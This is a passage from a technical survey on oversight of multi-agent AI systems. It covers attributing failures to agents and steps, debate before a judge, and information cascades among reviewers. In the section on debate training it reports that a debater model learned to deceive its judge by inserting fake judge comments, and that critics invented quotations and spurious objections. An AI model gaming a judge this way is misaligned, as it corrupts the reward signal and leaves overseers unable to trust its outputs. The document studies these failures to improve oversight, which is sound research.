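Both definitions also treat the outcome of a corrected run as certain. A language model may reply differently each time, so the writer might still introduce a new bug after a better step 1. If the corrected run succeeds in six reruns out of ten, it is unclear under either definition whether the step was decisive. The experts who labelled Zhang and colleagues' logs read them and judged what a correction would have done, without rerunning the agents. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the stricter position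 that attributing a failure to an agent's history requires actually running the counterfactual.

### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. Captain-Agent, a program that assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 logs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 average about 52 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs specialists. The tasks are questions that require web searches and several stages of reasoning.

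The researchers tried three ways of using a language model to find the faulty agent and step. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly decided which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Random guessing finds the right step in 19.1% of the short logs and 4.2% of the long ones, so the best method was hardly better than chance at this.

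The faulty agent is easier to identify than the faulty step because a team has only a few agents. A program can also name the right agent for the wrong reason, for example by blaming the orchestrator whenever the plan looks vague.

### Tracing errors through a log

The 2026 methods improved on this mainly by working out which steps depended on which. The most visible mistake in a log is often a consequence of an earlier one. In an example from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the user wanted places within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator noted the limit at step 14, the web-browsing agent ignored it at step 16, and the violation became visible at step 19.

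Their method, CHIEF, works in three stages:

1. A language model divides the log into subtasks and draws a graph of them. For each agent it lists what the agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and it links steps that pass data to one another.
2. For each subtask, the model writes a description of what success would look like. It then works backwards from the end, compares each subtask with its description and collects suspicious steps.
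3. It screens the suspects. A step that received good inputs and produced a bad output is a likely origin, while a step that received bad inputs sends the search further back. If a planner and a worker went round in circles, the model checks whether the planner kept repeating itself or the worker kept failing at sensible new plans. It drops errors that a later step corrected.

The graph isn't enough by itself. On the long logs, giving the model the graph without the other two stages raised step accuracy from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%.

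EMFA, the method presented in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back to every step that supplied information to it. It then works forwards, marking where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The two searches produce at most four suspects, and a language model judges which repair would have made the run succeed. Without the tracing search, step accuracy on the long logs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

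A third method, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), links two steps only if a language model judges that the second would not have happened without the first and that the first was enough to cause it. After picking out a first suspect, it searches around that step for one whose correction would bring the team's answer closer to the correct answer.

The table gives percentages on Who&When. FAMAS, an older method that Wang, Wu and colleagues used for comparison, reruns the failed task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs. Some methods receive the correct answer to the task as well as the log, but an overseer often won't have that answer.

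| Method | Given the correct answer? | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log in one prompt | No | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| CHIEF | No | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| EMFA | No | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| CHIEF | Yes | 76.8 | 52.0 | 77.6 | 29.3 |
| DCFA, best model for each set | Yes | – | 53.2 | – | 24.1 |
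| FAMAS | Yes | 55.6 | 23.8 | 62.1 | 41.4 |

Over all 184 logs, EMFA found the right agent in 69% and the right step in about 45%, roughly three times the step accuracy of 2025. No method leads in every comparison. FAMAS has the best step accuracy on long logs, but it used about 432,000 tokens per log, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. Small differences mean little on a benchmark of this size. On the 58 long logs, EMFA found the right step in two more logs than CHIEF did.

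With so few logs, researchers may also have fitted their methods to the labellers' habits. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) give some reason for this worry in *ASCon*. They trained a small model on 3,208 failed runs from a collection introduced in *AgenTracer* (2026), where a program had established the cause of failure by planting errors or replaying runs with corrections. The model identified the right agent in 81.0% of new runs from the same collection and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, its accuracy was 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps.

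Its scores still helped a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5% when Jiang and colleagues gave it the scores. That is close to EMFA's overall figure. Stronger models may do even better, but newer ones won't necessarily. EMFA worked best with GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models Liao and colleagues tried.

In all these logs, only one agent acts at each step, and the order of the steps is known exactly. Programs still pick the wrong step more than half the time on Who&When as a whole. Turn-taking may make blame easier to assign, but most of the difficulty evidently remains even when the complete order is known.

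### What each agent had seen

Faulty agents are hard to identify partly because the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it had read. If a reviewer approves code that breaks the plan, the reviewer may have missed the conflict, or the orchestrator may never have passed the plan on. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers could not reliably assign blame from outputs alone.

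Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, tests how much this matters. It has 220 failed runs from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. Each run's log includes the instructions, the exact text that every component received and the system's design. Chen and colleagues gave an attribution program the full logs, then logs with parts removed.

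| What the program could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the design and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The steps were in the same known order in every condition. Adding the inputs and design information to the outputs raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, so a record of what each agent had seen helps considerably in finding the fault even when the order of actions is known. An overseer can also keep that record for agents acting in parallel.

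Each run also comes with a working copy of the system, so a program can go back to a suspicious step, change it and see what happens. Replaying steps this way raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. The program replayed single steps, and a more thorough search might improve accuracy more.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. For Magentic-One, the program found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. A bad plan may look reasonable until the work built on it fails, and by then many later steps look worse.

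People also disagree about which agent and which step were at fault. Before discussing the cases, TraceElephant's expert annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the programs' apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings of the log.

### A pipeline with recorded handoffs

The faulty agent should be easiest to identify in a short pipeline with a fixed turn order and a checkable answer at every stage. Barrak (2025) built such a pipeline in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor sees that answer and gives its own, and a critic sees both and gives the final one. Barrak assigned GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the three roles in eight combinations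 and tested them on 673 questions about programming, logic and general reasoning.

The system recorded every stage's input and output and compared each answer with the correct one. An agent *repaired* an error if it received a wrong answer and gave the right one, and did *harm* if it did the reverse. When the final answer was wrong, a simple rule assigned the blame:

- If the executor was right, the critic is to blame.
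- If the planner was right and the executor wrong, the executor is to blame.
- If the planner and the executor were both wrong, the planner is to blame.

Repair rates ranged from 1.27% with Gemini as executor to 10.01% with Claude as executor, and harm rates ranged from 0.25% to 1.90%. Barrak describes these rates as totals over all the experiments, but they match whole numbers of questions from AGIEval, the general-reasoning set, where the counts add up exactly. The eight teams gave 2,104 answers on that set, and the planners were wrong 377 times. Later agents repaired 179 wrong answers and made 30 right ones wrong, leaving 228 wrong final answers.

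Checking by later agents was clearly worthwhile on these questions, with about six repairs for each case of harm. The record also shows which models suit which role. As planner on this set, GPT-4o was wrong 40.5% of the time and Gemini 7.4%, so anyone using GPT-4o in that role has an obvious reason to switch.

The verdicts on individual failures are less informative. The rule assigns blame to the executor or critic only when one of them spoiled a right answer, so it assigns the planner at least 198 of the 228 failures, or 87%. In those 198 cases, all three agents gave a wrong answer, and the rule picks the planner because it went first. Barrak concludes that the planner has the most influence on the outcome, which may be true, but some of these questions may have been too hard for all three models. One could test this by replacing the planner's wrong answer with the right one and checking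 whether the later agents keep it. The recorded handoffs make that experiment easy to set up, but the blame rule doesn't include it.

The rule also needs the correct answer to every question. In real work, an overseer would have to rely on tests or another model's judgement instead. The structured pipelines that kept these records cost two to three times as much as a single model and took up to ten times as long. In some combinations they were far more accurate than simple pipelines, and three copies of Claude gained 36 percentage points on the programming questions. Barrak attributes the gain to the structured handoffs. Both kinds of pipeline used the same fixed order, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of turn-taking.

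### When actions overlap

The main definitions of the problem have turn-taking built in. Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Liao and colleagues and the study that introduced CHIEF all assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. ASCon likewise assigns each step to one agent and links it to the next step in time. Controllers in Captain-Agent and Magentic-One decide who acts as the work goes along, so most of the evidence concerns a turn order chosen during the run. The exception is Barrak's pipeline, where the order is not chosen during the run.

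In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that how agents collaborate affects which failures an analyst can observe and attribute, and they call this link underexplored. The standard definition has several problems when agents act in parallel.

"Earliest" may have no clear meaning. In the stale-read example above, agent A was still writing code that used a function when agent B searched for uses of it, found none and renamed it. A's action started first, but B's finished first. The happened-before relation doesn't order A's save and B's rename either, because neither could have influenced the other.

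It is also unclear what a correction would be. Both agents acted sensibly given what they had read. The run would have succeeded if B had waited for A to finish, or if A had checked the name again before saving, but the definition only covers replacing a wrong action with a right one, not changing when an action happens. A program that must name a faulty agent will still name one, and the overseer may then retrain that agent instead of changing the schedule.

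Two actions may be harmful only in combination. Suppose agent A deletes an old backup and agent B deletes the new one. Keeping either copy would have saved the data, so both deletions are decisive. If A went first, the standard rule assigns blame to A, although B deleted the last copy. Chen and colleagues' rule assigns it to B, because B's deletion made the loss inevitable. If the deletions happened in the same simultaneous round, both have the same step number and neither rule singles out one agent. A benchmark that accepts only one name would then arbitrarily mark a program wrong for naming the other agent.

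Conversely, when either of two errors alone would have made the run fail, there is no decisive error. This already happens when agents take turns. The DCFA study extends the definition to cover this case by blaming the step whose correction most reduces the failure. In its example, a web-browsing agent returns incomplete definitions for a programming puzzle, the orchestrator passes them on, and an assistant then invents a solution. Correcting the first two steps helps somewhat, but correcting the invented solution helps most, so the assistant is blamed.

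DCFA measures the effect of a correction by repairing the log from the beginning up to a given step and comparing the result with a repair that stops one step earlier. The credit each step receives therefore depends on the order of the steps. When actions happen in parallel, an analyst would have to choose an order for the repairs or average over all possible orders, as the Shapley value does.

Parallel runs are also harder to replay. A program can rerun a sequential log from step 12 by restoring the state after step 11 and continuing. A parallel run has no single state after step 11, so the program would have to restore every agent's context, every message in transit and every command still running, and then reproduce the delays. If agent A in the stale-read example wrote its code faster on the rerun and saved it before B's search, B would find the new code, and the failure would disappear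 without any correction. An analyst who had changed an unrelated step in that rerun might conclude that the step was decisive. Several reruns without any change would guard against this by showing how often the failure disappears by itself.

The newest way to produce reliable labels also depends on exact replay. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs. Its pipeline replays the first part of a successful run exactly and then plants an error, so the cause is known without anyone judging it. To do the same for parallel agents, a researcher would have to define "the first part" as a consistent global state and control the timing up to that point.

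Graph-based methods may adapt to parallel logs better than the others, since they already follow the flow of information instead of the sequence of steps. At present, a language model infers most of the links in these graphs. When Jiang and colleagues replaced time order in ASCon with links inferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the results were no better overall, and step accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points on coding and mathematics runs. This is slight evidence that a known order helps, but both versions described the same sequential runs, in which neighbouring steps usually depend on each other. For parallel agents, a builder could record the messages and reads directly instead of having a model infer the links.

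### A comparison that would settle the question

These results don't show whether blame is easier to assign when agents take turns, because none of the studies ran the same team both in turns and in parallel. Comparing Who&When scores with scores from a separate collection of parallel runs wouldn't show this either, because the teams, tasks, log lengths and kinds of mistake would all differ.

A fair test would run the same agents on the same tasks with the same tools under four protocols: a fixed turn order, the same order with each agent's work hidden from the others until the round ends, simultaneous rounds, and asynchronous execution. If attribution were as hard with the work hidden as it is without turns, the benefit of turn-taking would come from agents seeing each other's work rather than from acting in order.

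In each version, the researcher would plant the same fault in the same agent's work, so the right answer is known. Every log would record what each agent had read as well as what it did. Otherwise the test would partly measure log quality, which made a large difference in TraceElephant. The researcher would rerun each failed run several times, with and without the planted fault, to separate the fault's effect from luck and timing. The attribution program's output options would also need to include "these two actions together" and "the schedule", because forcing it to name one agent would bias the test against parallel runs.

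Testing only with planted faults would make failures in parallel teams look easier to explain than they are, because it leaves out the failures that only overlapping actions can cause. The test should also include ordinary runs, and count the unexplained failures as well as the percentage explained. Suppose a team fails 100 times in 1,000 jobs when its agents take turns, and the program explains half of the failures. If the parallel version fails 200 times in the same jobs and the program explains 60%, the program's accuracy is higher, but 80 failures remain unexplained instead of 50.

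The test would have to be much larger than Who&When. With step accuracy near 45%, a researcher needs about 1,550 failed runs under each protocol for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Detecting a 20-point difference with the same probability would take about 100 runs under each.

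## Debate before a judge: speaking in turn or at the same time

Reading logs takes time, and an overseer may fail to recognise a mistake even after finding the line that contains it. Debate gives a second agent a reason to point it out. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. It relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If so, a judge who couldn't answer the question alone may still see which side is right, and a developer can train models by rewarding the side that wins.

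Debates before a judge usually follow one of two formats, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe as sequential and simultaneous in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument for the same round before replying. In a simultaneous debate, each speaker has read only the arguments from earlier rounds. The judge reads a single transcript in either case, so one argument comes first on the page even in a simultaneous debate.

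### Three rounds in each format

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the program that removes duplicate customer records. Alice argues that it never merges the records of two different people, and Bob argues that it sometimes does. The table lists their arguments and the later arguments that could answer each one.

| Argument | Possible answers, sequential | Possible answers, simultaneous |
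|---|---|---|
| Alice 1: it merges records only if the email addresses match | Bob 1, 2 and 3 | Bob 2 and 3 |
| Bob 1: couples may share an email address | Alice 2 and 3 | Alice 2 and 3 |
| Alice 2: it also compares surnames | Bob 2 and 3 | Bob 3 |
| Bob 2: a test run merged rows 12 and 80 | Alice 3 | Alice 3 |
| Alice 3: those rows are one person, entered twice | Bob 3 | None |
| Bob 3: the two rows have different dates of birth | None | None |

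In the sequential debate, Bob has six chances to answer Alice, and she has three chances to answer him. Over *n* rounds, the second speaker has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 chances and the first has *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so the second speaker gets one more per round. In the simultaneous debate, each speaker has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 chances, which is three when *n* = 3.

Alice can't reply to Bob's last argument in either format, so if he invented the dates of birth, she can't tell the judge. In the simultaneous debate, Bob can't reply to her last argument either, so either side could save a made-up claim for the end. Speaking at the same time treats the two sides equally, but it leaves two arguments unanswered instead of one. It also makes the exchange less direct. Bob's point about dates of birth is a good reply to Alice's claim that the rows are one person, but in a simultaneous round he would have to guess that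 she was about to make it.

### What ideal debaters could settle

Complexity theorists compare debate formats by the hardest questions each could settle. They assume the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is a polynomial-time program that applies a fixed rule without mistakes. A format settles a question if the side with the right answer can win with high probability, whatever the other side does.

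A judge who checks a single written argument can settle problems in NP. With two debaters who take turns for polynomially many steps and see every move, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. For example, suppose the question is whether there is an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is an *x*₃, and so on, that makes a certain formula true. Alice argues that there is. She picks *x*₁, Bob picks *x*₂ to try to make the formula false, and she picks *x*₃ after seeing his choice. At the end, the judge puts the chosen values into the formula and checks it. If the statement is true, Alice can always find picks that make the formula true, and if it is false, Bob can always prevent this.

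With 100 yes-or-no variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations of values, and the judge checks only one. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form. Debate with public turns can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could work out which side wins by exploring the possible debates one at a time.

Debate in public simultaneous rounds can decide the same class of problems as debate in turn. The debaters can imitate turn-taking by leaving one of the two messages blank in each round, so they can decide at least as many problems. They can't decide more if the right side has to win by a clear margin, because a computer can still work backwards from the last round with polynomial memory. This is possible because each side's near-best random strategy in a round needs only a short list of possible messages.

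Secrecy makes a larger difference. In a refereed game, the judge questions each side privately, and neither sees the other's questions or answers. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in 1997 that one such round is enough for PSPACE, so a single private exchange can replace a long public debate. With polynomially many private rounds, the judge can settle every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. This class, EXP, contains PSPACE, and researchers generally believe it is larger.

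| Format | What ideal debaters can settle |
|---|---|
| Many public turns | PSPACE |
| Many public simultaneous rounds | PSPACE |
| One round of private questions to each side | PSPACE |
| Many rounds of private questions | EXP |

The limit for private rounds follows from a method that Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo published in 1992. Their method solves games with hidden information in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, and a game with polynomially many rounds has a tree of at most exponential size.

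### How secrecy helps a judge

Suppose each side submits a calculation in two halves and names the half of its opponent's calculation that the judge should check. The judge has time to check only the named halves. One side is honest, and the other has to put an error in its own calculation. If the dishonest side speaks second, the honest side has already named a half to check, so the dishonest side puts the error in the other half. If the dishonest side speaks first, its opponent sees the error and names the half that contains it.

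Under a fixed speaking order, the judge always finds the error if the dishonest side speaks first and never finds it if that side speaks second. An overseer who knew which side was honest could have it speak second, but would have little need for a debate. With sealed submissions, the judge finds the error half the time, whichever side is lying. Over several calculations, tossing a coin for the order each time would work as well as sealing, unless the dishonest side can hold off cheating until a toss lets it speak second.

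When researchers run simultaneous debates with language models, each side's arguments stay hidden from the other only until the round ends. Both sides then read everything, so these debates are more like the public rounds in the table than a refereed game.

These results use complexity classes to describe which questions perfect debaters could settle, and they don't predict how often a real judge will be right. The honest side's best reply may take more computation than any machine has, and a dishonest debater can make an argument so long that its opponent never finds the flaw in it. Kenton and colleagues add that the theory's guarantees apply only once training has brought the debaters to their best strategies, whereas most experiments instruct existing models to debate.

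Real judges also misapply the rule. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which their strongest judge model chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use the information.

### Accuracy in the two formats

In a large study of debate, Kenton and colleagues compared speaking in turn with speaking at the same time. They drew 128 questions with known answers from each of nine sets, which included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, and four models of varying strength acted as judges. Judges were about equally accurate in both formats, with no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the second speaker's extra reply was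 unimportant.

In another of their tests, cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy either. If two more rounds of replies helped judges so little, one extra reply was unlikely to make much difference.

Average accuracy can also hide a strong preference for one speaker. Suppose a judge with no such preference would be right 70% of the time, and favoring the second speaker adds 15 points when the correct side speaks second and subtracts 15 when it speaks first. The judge is then right 85% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second. If the correct side speaks first in half the debates, the average is still 70%.

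### A model that favoured the second speaker

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured which speaker won debates on 145 subjective questions. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. Four models debated in every pairing, for three rounds, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each of the six pairings produced 290 sequential debates, so a judge with no preference would have chosen the second speaker in about half of them. Haiku chose the second speaker significantly more often than that in every pairing except OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

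The format also affected how the models ranked. GPT-4o ranked above Gemini in simultaneous debates but slightly below it in sequential ones, while OpenAI's o3 came first and Claude Sonnet 4 second in both formats.

Having the last word is the obvious explanation for the second speaker's advantage, but the way sides were assigned could also explain it. Before each sequential debate, the opening speaker chose a side and its opponent took the other. The researchers had given the opening speaker a description of a judge whose outlook was designed to conflict with the model's own beliefs, and models often chose the side that such a judge would probably like. The actual judge did not have this outlook, since its instructions were simply to be objective. If it shared the debaters' usual beliefs, the second speaker would often have started with the more favourable side.

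The judge seems to have been biased towards particular sides. In the sequential debates, it favoured the same side of a question about 86% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues had each model in a pairing open some of these debates, which balances speaking order across models but not necessarily across sides. In their simultaneous debates, every model argued both sides of every question.

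### People who favoured the first speaker

The newest experiment found the opposite effect. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The sides took turns to set the scene, argue and rebut, so the second speaker had the last word. The judges hadn't read the story, and they earned a bonus for picking the culprit.

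Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study was mainly meant to test manipulative styles of argument, such as needless jargon and excessive length, and most of the debates included one. Among the 72 judges who read a debate without a manipulative style, the difference was larger, at 75% against 32%.

Overall, 61% of the judges chose the first speaker, and about 52% chose the culprit. Speaking order therefore seems to have mattered more than the truth. But the study used only four stories, and within each story the same side always spoke first. The correct side spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace. Among judges who explained their choice, 72% and 66% were right about these stories, compared with 51% and 29% for the two stories where the correct side spoke second. The stories where the correct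 side spoke first may simply have been easier.

In three stories, most of these judges favoured the side that spoke first, and in the fourth they were evenly split. Even if order had no effect and the researchers had tossed a coin to decide who opened each story, the more convincing side would have opened in all three of those stories one time in eight. Liu and colleagues report a far smaller probability of a chance result, below one in a thousand, because their calculation treats the 369 judges as independent and doesn't allow for differences between stories. Running each story in both orders would show whether judges favoured the first side because it spoke first or because it was more convincing.

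### How the three results can all hold

Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy and put the correct answer on each side equally often, so they could have found no difference between formats even if their judges favoured the second speaker. Carro and colleagues couldn't measure accuracy, because their questions had no agreed answers. A preference for one speaker is also likely to be clearest on such questions, because the arguments give the judge less to go on. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each speaking order, which makes a preference visible, but they ran no simultaneous debates for comparison.

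The judges also differed. A language model receives the whole transcript at once, with the unanswered argument at the end. Liu and colleagues' readers opened one speech at a time and had to wait before opening the next. The first speech also introduced them to the case, so it may have shaped how they understood the rest. Speaking last probably helped less in these debates too, because neither side could introduce new evidence in its rebuttal. These are only possible explanations, since no study has yet given the same debates to people and models in both orders.

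An overseer therefore can't assume that the first or the second speaker has the advantage. Which speaker has it may depend on the judge, so a developer who replaces human judges with a model could reverse the advantage without noticing.

### Swapping and randomising the order

In a simultaneous debate, neither argument in a round refers to the other, so a researcher can show the judge the same debate twice, swapping the order of the arguments in each round the second time. If the judge favors arguments because of their position on the page, that bias will either cancel out or produce two different verdicts.

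The same swap would make a sequential debate incoherent. If Bob's third argument in the example moved ahead of Alice's, the judge would read his reply to a claim she hadn't yet made. Carro and colleagues instead held a new debate in which the other model opened. This balances the speaking order, but the new debate has new arguments, so a different verdict might not be due to the order.

Showing each debate twice, once with each answer first, doubles the amount of judging. Kenton and colleagues concluded that it's enough to randomise which answer comes first. They found that judges often favoured the answer in one position, and did so more in debates than when a single model advised them. But using both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy, and it reduced the variation in results only slightly.

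That advice suits a benchmark or a long training run, where errors in the two directions can average out. It gives less protection to a single important decision. If a judge is right 63% of the time in one order and 41% in the other, a coin toss determines which accuracy the overseer gets. For a decision such as whether to release a program, it would be safer to run the debate in both orders and treat the question as undecided if the verdicts differ.

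Simultaneous rounds remove the second speaker's extra information, but a judge can still favor the argument that comes first or last on the page. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used simultaneous rounds and swapped the order of the arguments to address both problems. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges answered before and after reading. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer and took questions.

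Model judges gave mixed results with the same kind of debate. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues show that people can benefit from a simultaneous debate. They did not compare it with a sequential one, so it is unclear whether the format contributed to the gain.

### Adding a rebuttal during training

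Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, including any that come from the speaking order. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this with mathematics problems. One model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, the judge, voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

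The researchers also trained Alice alone for comparison. She soon learned to deceive the judge, for instance by adding comments that appeared to come from the judge, and her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% alone and 77.3% when rewarded directly for correct answers.

They then added a third turn, in which Alice replied to Bob. With the standard judge, early experiments showed no advantage over two turns. With a weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words, both Alice's accuracy and the reliability of the verdicts were highest with three turns, lower with two and lowest when she worked alone. Alice was almost as accurate with three turns and the weaker judge as with two turns and the standard one.

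The third turn let Alice answer criticism and also gave her the last word, which Bob had held before. A fourth turn for Bob would help to separate these effects, because Alice would keep her rebuttal but lose the last word. The study also had no version in which Alice and Bob spoke at the same time.

The extra turn didn't make the debate more honest in tone. Under the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and errors, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. But the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did with two turns. This fits the idea that a false criticism does less damage when the other debater can reply to it.

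Bob's advantage also depended on how much he could write. In early runs without a word limit, his criticisms grew long and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They report that a similar 2026 study by Wells and colleagues found that training made solutions more accurate, while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

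### Rules for choosing the winner

A judge could instead announce in advance a precise rule, chosen to favour the side with the better case. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies such rules for debates in which the judge can check every argument but doesn't know how many each side had to choose from. In the main model, both sides make one argument each, at the same time.

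In one example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. There are 40 past cases. One economist can cite 32 of them and the other can cite 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist is which and has time to check only four cases from each. Both can easily supply four, so the politician can't tell from the number of cases submitted which side has more. But the economist with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 possible sets of four, and the one with 8 can choose from 70.

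One solution is to publish a random ranking of every set that either economist might submit and declare the higher-ranked set the winner. The ranking has nothing to do with economics, but the side with more sets to choose from will probably have the top-ranked one. The weaker side has it with probability 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.2%.

This rule works equally well if the economists speak in turn. Each should submit their highest-ranked set whatever the other does, so the second speaker gains nothing from seeing the first submission.

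Heckett and Conitzer's second rule has an even lower error rate, below 0.004%, but it requires each economist to know which cases the other can cite. The politician marks about one set in 220 at random. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and a random table drawn up beforehand determines which of two marked sets wins. The stronger side has about 160 marked sets and the weaker side usually has none or one, so the stronger side almost always has a set that beats anything its opponent could submit. It can safely submit that set first, so the low error rate doesn't depend on simultaneous moves either.

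Under other judging rules, the outcome does depend on the speaking order. If each of three arguments beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, a second speaker who can use any of the three always wins. A judge who uses such a rule needs sealed submissions.

Longer debates are harder to cover. In principle, one can describe a debate with many turns as if each side made a single choice, picking a complete plan for how to respond to anything the other might argue. But the judge sees only the debate that takes place, not the plans. Suppose the first speaker can argue L or R, and the second then argues L or R. The second speaker has four plans: always L, always R, copy the first speaker, or do the opposite. If the first speaker argues L, "always L" and "copy" produce the same transcript, so the judge has to give the same verdict for both.

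The two speakers' plans can combine in eight ways, but there are only four possible transcripts. If the speakers submitted their plans simultaneously, the judge could assign a winner to each combination and would have 2⁸ = 256 rules to choose from. When they speak in turn, the judge can only assign a winner to each transcript, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how low a judge can keep the error rate under such limits. Even without these limits, deciding whether a game has a rule that never picks the wrong side is NP-complete, although calculating a given rule's error rate takes only polynomial time.

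## What agents do when they see each other's moves first

The two agents in a debate have a reason to disagree, but in most teams the agents all look for the right answer, and the overseer takes their agreement as a sign that they have found it. The main argument against turn-taking is that agreement is good evidence only if the agents reached it independently. If three reviewers take turns and all approve, the second has read the first approval and the third has read both, so an overseer who finds three approvals more convincing than one may be counting the same judgement three times.

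### How sensible agents follow each other into a mistake

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that agents who see each other's moves first can go wrong even when every agent reasons perfectly. The result is an information cascade, which *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) defines as beginning when an agent's decision no longer depends on its own private information.

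Suppose a line of reviewers must decide whether a program is safe or faulty, and both are equally likely at the outset. Each reviewer runs a private test that gives the right result 70% of the time. It sees the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them, picks the more probable answer, and tosses a coin if the two are equally probable. If the program is in fact faulty, the run goes like this:

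1. The first reviewer follows its test, so it answers "faulty" with probability 0.7.
2. If the second reviewer's test agrees with the first verdict, it repeats that verdict. If not, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin. The chance of two "faulty" verdicts is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595, and the chance of two "safe" verdicts is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195.
3. After two matching verdicts, the third reviewer's test can't outweigh them, so it repeats them whatever its test shows. The fourth learns nothing from the third and does the same, as does everyone after it.
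4. After two different verdicts, which happens with probability 0.21, the evidence cancels out and the next two reviewers start afresh.

A long sequence therefore settles on the right answer with probability 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. On average the cascade starts after two or three reviewers, and adding more reviewers after that makes no difference.

If 11 reviewers submit sealed verdicts and the majority wins, the chance of a right answer is the chance that at least six tests are right:

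Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11−*k*), for *k* from 6 to 11, which is about 92%.

Even three sealed verdicts, at 78%, do better than a sequence of any length. The difference is larger still when all the reviewers agree.

| | Sealed verdicts | Verdicts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 reviewers, final answer right | 92% | 75% |
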